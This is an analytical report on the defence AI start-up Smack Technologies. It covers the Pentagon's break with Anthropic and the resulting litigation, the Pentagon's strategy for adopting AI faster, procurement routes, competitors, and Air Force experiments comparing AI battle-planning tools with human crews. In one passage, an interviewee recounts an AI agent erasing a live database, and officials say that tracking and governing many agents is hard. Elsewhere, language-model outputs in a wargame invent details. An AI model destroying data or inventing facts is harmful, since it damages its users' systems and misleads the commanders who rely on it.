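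In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

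The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, but held that the 2018 law was broader and required no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and would not have needed the company's public advocacy as a reason.

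Lin's account fits the public posts better, since Hegseth complained at length about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". Katsas's account fits the timing of the ultimatum, which Hegseth tied to a contract term. Both motives could have been present. The legal question would then be whether the Pentagon would have gone as far without the public criticism.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of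 Activities* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast. No decision had turned up by early December.

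The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the Pentagon can choose other suppliers, and it has largely done so. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would move by the end of the month. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September.

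### Did the break help Smack?

The Reuters report in The Star says the break sent the armed services "scrambling to diversify their AI vendors" and turned start-ups like Smack "from afterthoughts into hot commodities". Its direct evidence is Markoff's account of pressure from the Marine Corps and the Navy in the spring. Markoff was in a position to know, but he was also raising money, and the report doesn't quote either service confirming his account.

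Other suppliers described a similar demand. Jason Rathje, who runs webAI's public-sector business, told Defense One in March that defence organisations wanted "sovereignty", meaning control over the model, the data and the computers it runs on. This demand is the most plausible way the dispute could have helped Smack. A small model on the military's own hardware keeps working even if its maker objects to an operation or goes out of business, but the military would still need the maker for new versions.

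Some of the demand for military AI would have existed without the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Investor Sherman Williams reported "strong pull signals" from Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command, but Indo-Pacific Command had already been using AI extensively at its headquarters for more than a year. The Army announced Project Aria, an effort to develop AI tools for soldiers' own problems, the week after the break, but had been preparing it during the dispute.

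Smack's March release already named the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab as customers. The $32 million was almost certainly in place before Trump's order, because companies rarely find a dozen investors and settle terms with them in three days. The prototype contracts that Smack announced in July came from the same two customers, who may have moved faster because of the break but already knew the company.

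Smack did not take over Claude's work either. In September, Michael named the replacements as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said that users of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-supported software for intelligence, targeting and command, liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael was defending his own decision, so his comparison of quality is weak evidence, but he had no obvious reason to misstate which companies had taken over. Omega does a narrower job than any of these models. It has some overlap with Claude, because Amodei listed "operational planning" among the military's uses of Claude, but a staff that had lost its general assistant could not have replaced it with Omega.

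The App Association (2026), a trade group, told the D.C. Circuit that the ban placed a heavy burden on small businesses that supply software to the government and its contractors. A firm that had built its product on Claude had to rebuild the parts it sold to the Pentagon. Smack was better placed because it trains most of its models itself, though it would have had to stop using any Claude model among the few it takes from other companies.

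Smack's business was already growing, and the break most likely sped it up. The break gave officers a new reason to want several suppliers and models they could run themselves, when Hegseth was already ordering them to adopt AI faster. Markoff's account doesn't separate those two pressures. Contract records could help if they showed that the Marine Corps or the Navy expanded an order or moved up a delivery date soon after 27 February and gave the loss of Claude as the reason.

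## The Pentagon's orders to adopt AI faster, and what its contracts are worth to Smack

Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the break with Anthropic. In it he ordered every part of the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pentagon issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth gave a follow-up speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

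Hegseth used "AI-first" to mean that commands should ask how they would have designed their procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild them that way. A strike-planning staff, for example, might replace its fixed three-day planning cycle with a single plan that it updates continuously. This suits Smack, because commanders who only want to speed up their existing work a little might settle for simpler software.

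The memorandum set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader who reports progress monthly. Agent Network, the closest to Smack's business, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-supported simulation, which Markoff calls Smack's real advantage, so the Pentagon could become a customer for Smack's simulated wars or a competitor. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. The other four cover deterrence, office work, the GenAI.mil platform and turning intelligence into weapons.

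Hegseth attached dates to most of this:

| Order | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Name an AI lead in each service and command, and three further projects to speed up | 30 days | 8 February |
| Submit plans for hiring AI specialists | 60 days | 10 March |
| Set benchmarks for the objectivity of models | 90 days | 9 April |
| Put "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts | 180 days | 8 July |
| Demonstrate the seven projects with real users | Six months | 9 July |
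| Deploy the latest commercial models | 30 days from each public release | Continuing |

The fourth order led to the quarrel with Anthropic. Hegseth gave his officials until July to change their contracts but demanded Anthropic's agreement by 27 February. There are no known public limits on the military's use of Omega, so the clause probably doesn't hurt Smack.

Another contract term, which matters more to a small supplier, requires programme managers to buy AI systems built from replaceable parts and documented well enough for other firms to connect their own software without the main contractor's help. Smack could then connect Omega to a larger system such as Maven instead of trying to replace it. The same rule would make it easier for the Pentagon to remove Omega later and try a rival product.

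Hegseth also told officials to remove obstacles in data sharing, hiring, contracting, security approvals and testing. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI chief has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed, which gives commanders a reason to include a product like Omega even if it doesn't solve a problem they have.

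### What the Pentagon had delivered by December

According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. The department named the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners, and Palantir and a smaller firm called Lumbra as suppliers. Smack was not on the list, although the project covers much of what Omega does.

The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises commanders options "within seconds". Most of its claims are in the future tense, including a promise of rigorous testing during development and use. It gives no figures for users or time saved. The project launched on schedule, but the announcement doesn't show that it has changed how commands plan.

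The Air Force also issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's. In it, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told leaders to "dismantle barriers" (Department of the Air Force, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later officials were working to near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026). The command could become a customer for Smack if the company can extend Alpha from troops to autonomous machines.

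Hegseth's memorandum gives no total cost. The money comes from existing programmes, the large tax and spending law of 2025, and a reserve the Pentagon creates by holding back part of other budgets. Small Wars Journal puts the Pentagon's spending on AI programmes at $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025, the year before the strategy. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Planning software would compete for a much smaller share.

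### The case for haste, and who checks the results

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race that the slower side loses, however good its procedures are. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", by which he seems to have meant AI that does not do quite what its users intended. In March, Markoff said in Smack Technologies' release that faster decisions were "the only achievable goal before 2027", the year by which American officials say China's leader wants his forces ready to take Taiwan. Shipyards and missile factories take years to build, while a command can install software in weeks.

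Delay also has a drawback that test reports don't record, because a staff that waits two years for a perfect planning tool keeps planning by hand in the meantime. Hegseth wants operators to try software early and send comments within days, so that the supplier can correct it quickly. Commercial software firms work this way. It suits faults that users notice, so early use will improve Omega's maps and menus faster than its strategy. An officer will soon complain if Omega puts an air base in the wrong country, but may never notice that a plausible campaign plan is weaker than one the software missed, because nobody carries out both plans.

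People who work with AI agents disagree about how far to trust them. Illia Pashkov, who runs a firm called SINT Labs, told Defense One in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also cited a company whose agent erased a live database. He worried about a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A Pentagon intelligence-security official outside the project described great enthusiasm for building agents, but said that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge and acknowledged that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

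Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, made a more theoretical objection in July 2025. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. Some problems need more computation than that, so the model has to guess, however well it is trained. This reasoning is sound for a model that must reply at once, but it is a weak objection to agents, which can work through many intermediate steps or use a solver.

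The shortage of testers is a more practical problem. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, approves test plans for major programmes, judges the results and reports them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year. Less than eight months later he told the Pentagon to field AI at wartime speed.

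Hegseth's demand for the latest models within 30 days adds to the testing officials must do. If four suppliers each release a new model every three months, officials have sixteen versions a year to check, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. Hegseth listed testing among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", but he did not make clear whether he wants them to test faster or test less. Testing faster would need more people and better test equipment.

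Omega is probably too small to come under DOT&E, which concentrates on the largest programmes. The commands that try it will have to judge it, and they work under orders that reward adoption. Under the memorandum, the AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Speed and use are easy to measure, but the effect on missions is very hard to measure in peacetime, so a project leader under pressure will naturally report speed and use.

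Congress has been somewhat more cautious. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, compares Hegseth's demand for speed with the binding rules in the defence law for fiscal 2026. Both armed services committees had proposed teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements that Congress has put into law. But an office required to assess a model can't do it properly without enough staff.

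### How a prototype becomes a purchase

Hegseth can order the services to try software quickly, but a trial earns a company little. Smack needs the services to buy Omega year after year, and that takes several decisions by different people.

Most young firms start with an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible contract that falls outside most procurement rules. The two sides can negotiate terms such as software ownership and payment by milestone, and a company can sign without first building the accounting department that ordinary defence contracts require. Many of these agreements pass through a consortium. The U.S. Navy uses one such consortium for information warfare. Its members, managed by a private organisation called ATI, submit short papers proposing solutions. The consortium had 219 members and had received about 81 papers when the Navy described one of its awards.

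The customer then tries the prototype. If it works, the Pentagon can legally give the same firm a production contract without a new competition, provided officials chose the firm competitively for the prototype. This is the most valuable feature of the agreement for a start-up, because a larger rival can't wait for the trial to end and then underbid it. Whether Smack won its agreements competitively is not public.

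A successful trial still doesn't commit anyone to buy. The U.S. Army says, for example, that an experimental missile launcher "remains a prototype demonstration and does not constitute a production decision". Someone with a budget has to want the product, and that person often works in a different office from the one that ran the trial.

The budget calendar makes this worse, because in early December 2026 the Pentagon is already finishing its request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. If a service decides in spring 2027 that it wants Omega, it would normally have to wait for the fiscal 2029 request to ask for a dedicated budget line, and the money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest. Even a firm with a successful product can run out of cash during that wait, which the industry calls the valley of death.

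Commands can bridge this gap with money from existing programmes, and a special Pentagon fund pays to move mature technology into production. The fund's awards for fiscal 2026 include $49.7 million for real-time command and control at the tactical edge, for the Army, and $35 million for a low-cost munition for the Marine Corps. One award of that size would be worth more than everything Smack is known to have won.

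Official figures on how many firms move from a prototype to a production contract are poor, and no rate for the whole Pentagon was found. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has reported that about half of its completed prototypes led to production contracts. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the unit looks for a military partner who wants the product before it starts, and projects that stop early don't count as completed.

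Even a production contract may bring in little at first. Firestorm Labs, a San Diego drone maker, won an Air Force contract worth up to $100 million, but the Air Force committed only $5,000 at the time of the award (Defense Daily). The Air Force has until December 2031 to place orders and doesn't have to order anywhere near the maximum.

### What Smack has won

Smack has named three customers for Omega whose agreements it has described in public, and they would use it for different things.

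The Joint Fires Network grew out of work by the American command in the Pacific. It is meant to let the services share targeting information, so that an Air Force commander and a Navy ship can each fire on targets the other has found. A network like this creates the planning problem that Omega is supposed to solve, which is deciding which launcher to use when many can reach the same target.

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory tests new equipment and ideas in exercises. For a large exercise in February 2024, it hired a modified oil-industry support ship and brought it up to a California beach to load cargo. The Marines hired the ship for the lessons, which informed the design of a future landing ship. Smack's contract could likewise give the laboratory what it wants without leading to an order for Omega.

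US Special Operations Command is a more promising buyer. It trains and equips special operations forces from all the services, including the Marine Raiders, where Smack's founders served. Unlike most commands, it has its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Markoff told DefenseScoop that the command signed an Other Transaction agreement with Smack in October, worth up to $7.5 million, to prototype Omega for joint campaigns. The founders' background probably helped them understand this customer and may have helped them get a hearing. Neither side has published how long the agreement lasts or how much of the $7.5 million is guaranteed.

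Stone reported that Smack announced in July that it had won the first two contracts, which the company valued at "more than seven figures" combined. But Smack already had both customers in March. An unsigned YesPress profile, *Smack Technologies*, was online by 12 June and already described both contracts as seven-figure deals from 2025. No separate July press release has turned up.

The July news may have been about a second phase of existing work, a new contract with an old customer, or an old contract that Smack hadn't described in public before. YesPress is a weak source, with no named author and much promotional language, but it can't have copied the figure from an announcement that came a month later. Smack probably gained less new business in July than the word "won" suggests. If it signed the contracts in 2025, the break with Anthropic can't have caused them.

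The phrase "more than seven figures" is also unclear. Read literally, it means at least eight figures, or $10 million. People often use it loosely for anything above $1 million. Smack has raised about $93 million, so the possible readings compare as follows:

| Reading | First two contracts | With all $7.5 million from Special Operations Command | Share of money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: just over $1 million together | $1 million | $8.5 million | 9% |
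| YesPress: seven figures each | $2 million to just under $20 million | $9.5 million to $27.5 million | 10% to 30% |
| Literal: eight figures together | $10 million or more | $17.5 million or more | 19% or more |

Other awards from the Warfighting Laboratory suggest the lower end. Reveal Technology received $3.2 million for twelve months' work on battlefield mapping software (Defense and Munitions, *Reveal Technology, Inc. receives $3.2M award with U.S. Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory*). AeroVironment received $2.67 million for prototype drone controllers (AFCEA, *Marines Acquire Drone Controllers*). If Smack's contract with the laboratory is similar in size, the Joint Fires Network would have to pay about $7 million for the combined total to reach eight figures. That is possible, but the loose reading or YesPress's lower figure seems more likely.

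Outsiders have trouble checking Smack's contracts. The Pentagon's daily list leaves out contracts below $7.5 million, as the title of ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* indicates. The drone-controller contract formally came from ATI, the consortium manager, so a search for the laboratory's own awards could easily miss it. Smack may also have contracts it can't discuss or prefers not to.

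Markoff told Military Times in September that Smack had contracts with three branches of the military and expected to have contracts with all six by the end of the year. DefenseScoop identifies the three as the Marines, the Air Force and the Navy. Smack's agreement with Special Operations Command doesn't count toward the six because the command is not a branch. With less than a month left in the year, no public award from the Army, the Space Force or the Coast Guard had turned up.

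Markoff also said in September that the company was moving from prototypes to production, and in October that he expected production in several branches within months. A command could fund that with money it already has. A lasting place in a service's budget will take longer because of the timing described earlier, unless an official started planning for Omega before Smack began talking about it.

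### What the investors must believe

Storm, whose firm backed Smack's first two rounds, wrote that the startup's contracts validated "the urgency and need for this technology". The contracts do show that several commands think the problem is worth some money. But they are weak evidence that the commands need the product, because a command uses a prototype contract to find out whether it does.

Smack's contracts don't cover its costs. If each employee costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, a moderate figure for American AI engineers, a staff of 85 would cost about $25 million a year, before computers or the hardware for Alpha. On the loose reading in the table, all the disclosed contracts, paid in full, would cover about four months of that; on the literal reading, $17.5 million would cover about eight. Investors pay for the rest, as is normal for a two-year-old company.

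Smack's valuation is private, so the returns its investors expect can only be illustrated with assumed numbers. Suppose they bought a fifth of the company for their $61 million, which would value it at $305 million, and hope to make five times their money. Smack would have to become worth about $1.5 billion, or more if it sells further shares before then. If buyers then pay ten times annual sales for the company, it would need sales of about $150 million a year, equivalent to twenty agreements the size of the one with Special Operations Command, each paid in full, every year.

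Trials alone will not produce that. The investors must think at least one service will adopt Omega across its headquarters, or Alpha will sell in large numbers, or Smack can extend its models well beyond strikes. Markoff told Military Times that users had asked for help coordinating humanitarian work, though no contract had yet focused on it. Arthur Karell of First In, which co-led the August round, said in the company's release that troops need "decision-making support at machine speed", but even if he is right, another supplier may provide it.

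### Who else sells planning software

Palantir is the hardest competitor for Smack to avoid. In September 2025 the Marine Corps, the service closest to Smack, agreed an enterprise licence that gives every Marine access to Palantir's Maven (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025)). To justify paying for Smack's Omega as well, it would have to do something Maven doesn't, or do the same things much better. Smack's best option may be to run Omega inside Maven, where Marines already work, though it would then depend on Palantir to reach its users.

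Scale AI, a much larger company that started by preparing training data for other firms' models, runs the Thunderforge planning project. Scale recently won a $500 million Pentagon contract, five times the size of its previous one, according to The Next Web. Thunderforge operates at the Pacific and European commands, two of the three commands that are partners in Agent Network.

Scale can also cite a test. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an item in Breaking Defense, reports that a defence research organisation found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. If that means 36 per cent less time, a ten-hour job would take six hours and 24 minutes. The summary doesn't name the organisation or give the number of teams, and the item was promoting an e-book by Scale. Mission analysis, in which a staff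 works out what its orders require, is also only the first part of planning. Still, this modest figure is better evidence than Smack's promise to turn days into minutes, because the test included control groups.

Onebrief is closer to Smack in age and purpose. Its software lets a military staff write a plan together, and a change in one place updates the maps, slides and orders that depend on it. In January 2026, the company announced that it had raised $200 million at a $2.15 billion valuation. Onebrief started with the documents that staffs already produce, while Smack started with models that propose what to do. A staff could use both, but each company has a reason to expand into the other's work.

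Prototype agreements can be large. DEFCON AI won one worth $115 million over five years, an average of $23 million a year, to modernise Marine Corps logistics (DEFCON AI). In the first year, it is to build the system through which the Marines will receive and approve new logistics software. That would make DEFCON AI awkward to replace, while Smack is paid under its known agreements to show what Omega can do.

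The number of small suppliers is also growing. Defense One described WarClaw, an agent tool released in April by the start-up EdgeRunner AI, as part of a shift from big-name general models to smaller ones that give the military more control. Smack described demand to its investors in much the same way, and its competitors presumably did too.

Smack's August round was not large compared with the total raised by defence start-ups, which The Next Web says had already reached tens of billions of dollars by the middle of August. Even if that total was only $20 billion, Smack's $61 million was about 0.3 per cent of it. In January, Onebrief had raised more than three times as much as Smack did. So much investment makes it easier for both Smack and its rivals to raise more money, which gives them more time while the services decide on Omega.

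## Air Force experiments comparing AI planning with human staff

The US Air Force has run the closest thing to a public test of what Smack sells. Since April 2025, in experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), it has timed battle managers solving battle problems on their own and then with AI software. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In some runs, the Air Force has also published how many of the resulting options would have worked. Companies send programmers to Las Vegas for about two weeks to write the software and correct it alongside the battle managers.

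The organisers use a model that divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the three 2025 experiments tested software for one of these choices. In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three in an event called MASH, adding "Multi" to the DASH name.

| Run | Task | Software teams | Operators |
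|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, allowed and useful against something on the battlefield | 4 companies, 1 military | US, Canadian |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 6 companies, 1 military | US |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military | US, Canadian, British |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military | US Air Force and Space Force |
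| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | Number not published | US Air Force and Space Force |

The 2025 dates come from the Air Force's photo captions. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* puts DASH 2 in September and DASH 3 in December. It mentions plans for three events in 2026, but no reports of a third had turned up by early December.

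### The 2025 results

In DASH 1, crews fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews had alone, with errors "on par with human error". Henley does not give the counts behind these ratios.

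DASH 2 was closer to Smack's business. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a complicated task may need two weapons on separate aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Finding them all takes time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, said the software made recommendations 16 times faster and offered 30 times as many solutions.

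Major General Robert Claude gave a different comparison in September. He said human staff had produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this made the software 120 times faster at producing a batch, or 400 times faster per option. Officials' figures for one experiment therefore give speed-ups ranging from 16 to 400 times. Officials have not explained the gap, though one figure may include time the crew spent using the software.

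Claude also said that not all the machine-made options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, so an officer needs more expertise to catch them than to catch absurd ones. For one company, about 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, but this was a projection rather than the result of a second test. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and said developers of a real system would have more time.

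The results from DASH 3 looked much better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, or false statements made up by a language model.

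In a later interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ohlund added several cautions. The organisers had deliberately stressed the crews and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Most of the crews had trained for air operations, and one enlisted airman had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data.

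People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The crews forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, and the best software did not. That is an advantage in war, when staffs also have too much to read. But the company with the 97 per cent score had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The published time of under a minute covers generating the options and probably leaves out this preparation. A staff with a new set of documents would have to wait for someone to repeat it.

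The validity figures of 70 and 97 per cent, recorded two months apart, are not directly comparable. The task, the scenarios and at least some of the operators had changed, and the 97 per cent is the best tool's result, while the 70 per cent is the result of one company that Ohlund chose as an example. DASH 3 also didn't resolve the problem that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually.

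### What the 2026 runs added

At MASH, the organisers linked tools from different companies, so that one recommended actions, another matched weapons to them and a third added the supporting forces. Errors can accumulate across these steps. The Air Force has not published a validity rate for MASH, but in a hypothetical case where each step was right 90 per cent of the time and errors were independent, about 73 per cent of the finished plans would be free of errors.

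The most specific result is an account from Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six with the tool, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The team's extra week of practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

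A Space Force officer led the crew at the July 2026 event, where teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs without the companies' software and further runs with it. Software from the Air Force's research laboratory measured each run in real time. The organisers therefore had numbers, but the official account gives no figures for time, options or validity. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) says the Air Force published that account on 8 September, which was more than six weeks after the event.

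### Whether Smack took part

No public information links Smack to any of these experiments. The Air Force asked DefenseScoop to keep the companies in DASH 2 anonymous and did not name those in DASH 3, so Smack could have taken part without outsiders knowing.

Companies that took part in the DASH experiments can say so publicly, as Raft did. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, Raft's software identified and responded to hostile formations in under two seconds with a 99 per cent success rate. This is Raft's own figure, and it does not measure how many complete plans would have worked. Smack would have had good reason to advertise a similar result, so the fact that it has not done so is weak evidence that it did not take part. The DASH results are at most evidence about the general kind of software that Omega is.

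### Many options and good options

Suppose a staff produces 3 options in 15 minutes, 2 of them workable, and software produces 30 in 10 seconds, 21 of them workable. These numbers are invented but resemble the DASH 2 results. The workable shares are almost the same, at 67 and 70 per cent. With the software, the commander gains 19 workable options but has to find and reject 9 bad ones instead of 1.

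The time the software saves depends on what the commander needs. If an officer takes a minute to check each option, checking all 30 of the software's options takes half an hour. The staff would have finished in 18 minutes, including three minutes of checking. But a commander who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first good one. If the officer checked the software's options in random order, finding it would take 1.4 checks on average, and the whole job would take just over a minute and a half.

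Both calculations assume that the officer catches every fault. If the officer catches only 6 of the 9 bad options and accepts all the good ones, 3 of the 24 options that pass the check would fail, and the commander would have no warning about which. Subtle errors of the kind Claude described therefore matter more than the same number of obvious ones.

In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, an officer would need five hours to check the options for one problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 would be invalid. A crew in battle won't read 300 options, so it will see only those the software ranks highest. The useful figure would be how many of the top three or five options work, but the Air Force has not published it.

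The number of options also doesn't show how much they differ. Three hundred plans might use the same aircraft and vary only the route. Software that suggests a single unfamiliar idea could be more useful. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft.

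A plan can be viable and tactically valid but still poor, such as one that uses six missiles to destroy a target when two would be enough. The published results don't show whether the software's best option beat the crew's best option. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. The published machine times probably don't include the time needed to improve such drafts.

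The experiments also cover only a small part of planning. Ohlund said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making that step 90 per cent shorter would cut total planning time by about 7 per cent. Some steps take much longer than others, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller. The problems in these experiments took crews minutes or an hour, so the results are more relevant to Omega's repair of plans during a fight than to its planning of a campaign lasting months.

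### How far to trust the comparison

None of the published accounts identifies who judged validity in 2025 or mentions whether the judges knew which options came from software. That matters because "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion. At MASH, the airmen and Space Force members using the tools also evaluated them, while the developers sat behind them and made changes at their request. This arrangement is useful for improving software but makes the evaluations less reliable, because people tend to think well of something they helped to build.

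By working together, the crews also learned the tools and the developers learned about the crews' problems. In DASH 1, the baseline always came first, so operators had more practice by the time they used the software. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software. But the operators had only days to learn each tool, and longer training might have improved the results with software.

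The headline comparison in DASH 3 is between the best tool and typical human performance. Some of the best tool's lead could be luck. If six equally good tools each had a true validity of 80 per cent and produced 30 options, the highest scorer would typically reach nearly 90 per cent by chance. That much luck would not explain 97 per cent, but without the other tools' scores, a buyer can't tell how well an average tool would perform. A fairer comparison would also include the best human crew.

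The Air Force has not published how many crews took part or how many options the judges examined. If its percentages are simple proportions rounded to whole numbers, the judges must have seen at least 21 human options and 29 from the best tool. Even with so few, chance alone would rarely produce a gap between 48 and 97 per cent if the options were independent. But options written by the same crew for the same problem are likely to share mistakes, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of options.

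The largest omission is an enemy that adapts. Public accounts of the series don't describe an opposing team that studied the software's plans and changed its own. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz described the DASH 2 scenario as a generic fight between red and blue forces, in which the attackers would drop bombs or shoot things down and leave. The July 2026 event included sudden changes to the rules of engagement (the limits on when troops may use force), and Ohlund said it focused on game theory, the study of choices that depend on what an opponent does. That is an improvement, but without results it is impossible to know how well the tools performed.

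Nearly all the figures come from Air Force public-affairs articles or from officials responsible for the programme, and no technical report with the underlying data has turned up. DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of DASH 2 but did not audit the scores. The figures still deserve more weight than a supplier's claims about itself, because the Air Force was not selling these products and its officials volunteered the unfavourable results about invalid plans. The error rates may be out of date, because AI models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025.

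### A wargame with a human enemy

The US Army War College instead had two teams of students plan against each other. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, War Room, 2025) describes a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covered a six-month crisis, the second two months of war in two turns, and the third 72 hours of intense fighting. The students used large language models to help write their plans but did most of the work by hand.

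The instructors also used a language model to help decide what happened. It compared the two teams' plans, looked for places where they conflicted and recommended an outcome. The instructors let it choose its own criteria, and it considered the balance between risk and decisiveness, the combined use of land, sea, air and other forces, and cooperation with allies. When large-scale fighting broke out, the instructors decided the result and the model estimated the losses. In one turn, it estimated that the Chinese side had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades in a failed landing.

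The model's reports sometimes contained made-up information, so instructors had to correct them before the students saw them. The government's AI service kept freezing and losing information, and the groups switched to commercial products. The instructors judged the game a success because students spent their time on planning instead of complicated rules. They did not compare the plans with those of a class working without AI, so the game can't show whether the models made planning faster or better.

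It improved on DASH by testing plans against an opponent who was trying to defeat them. However, similar language models helped to write and judge the plans, and a language model may favour plans that resemble its own writing.

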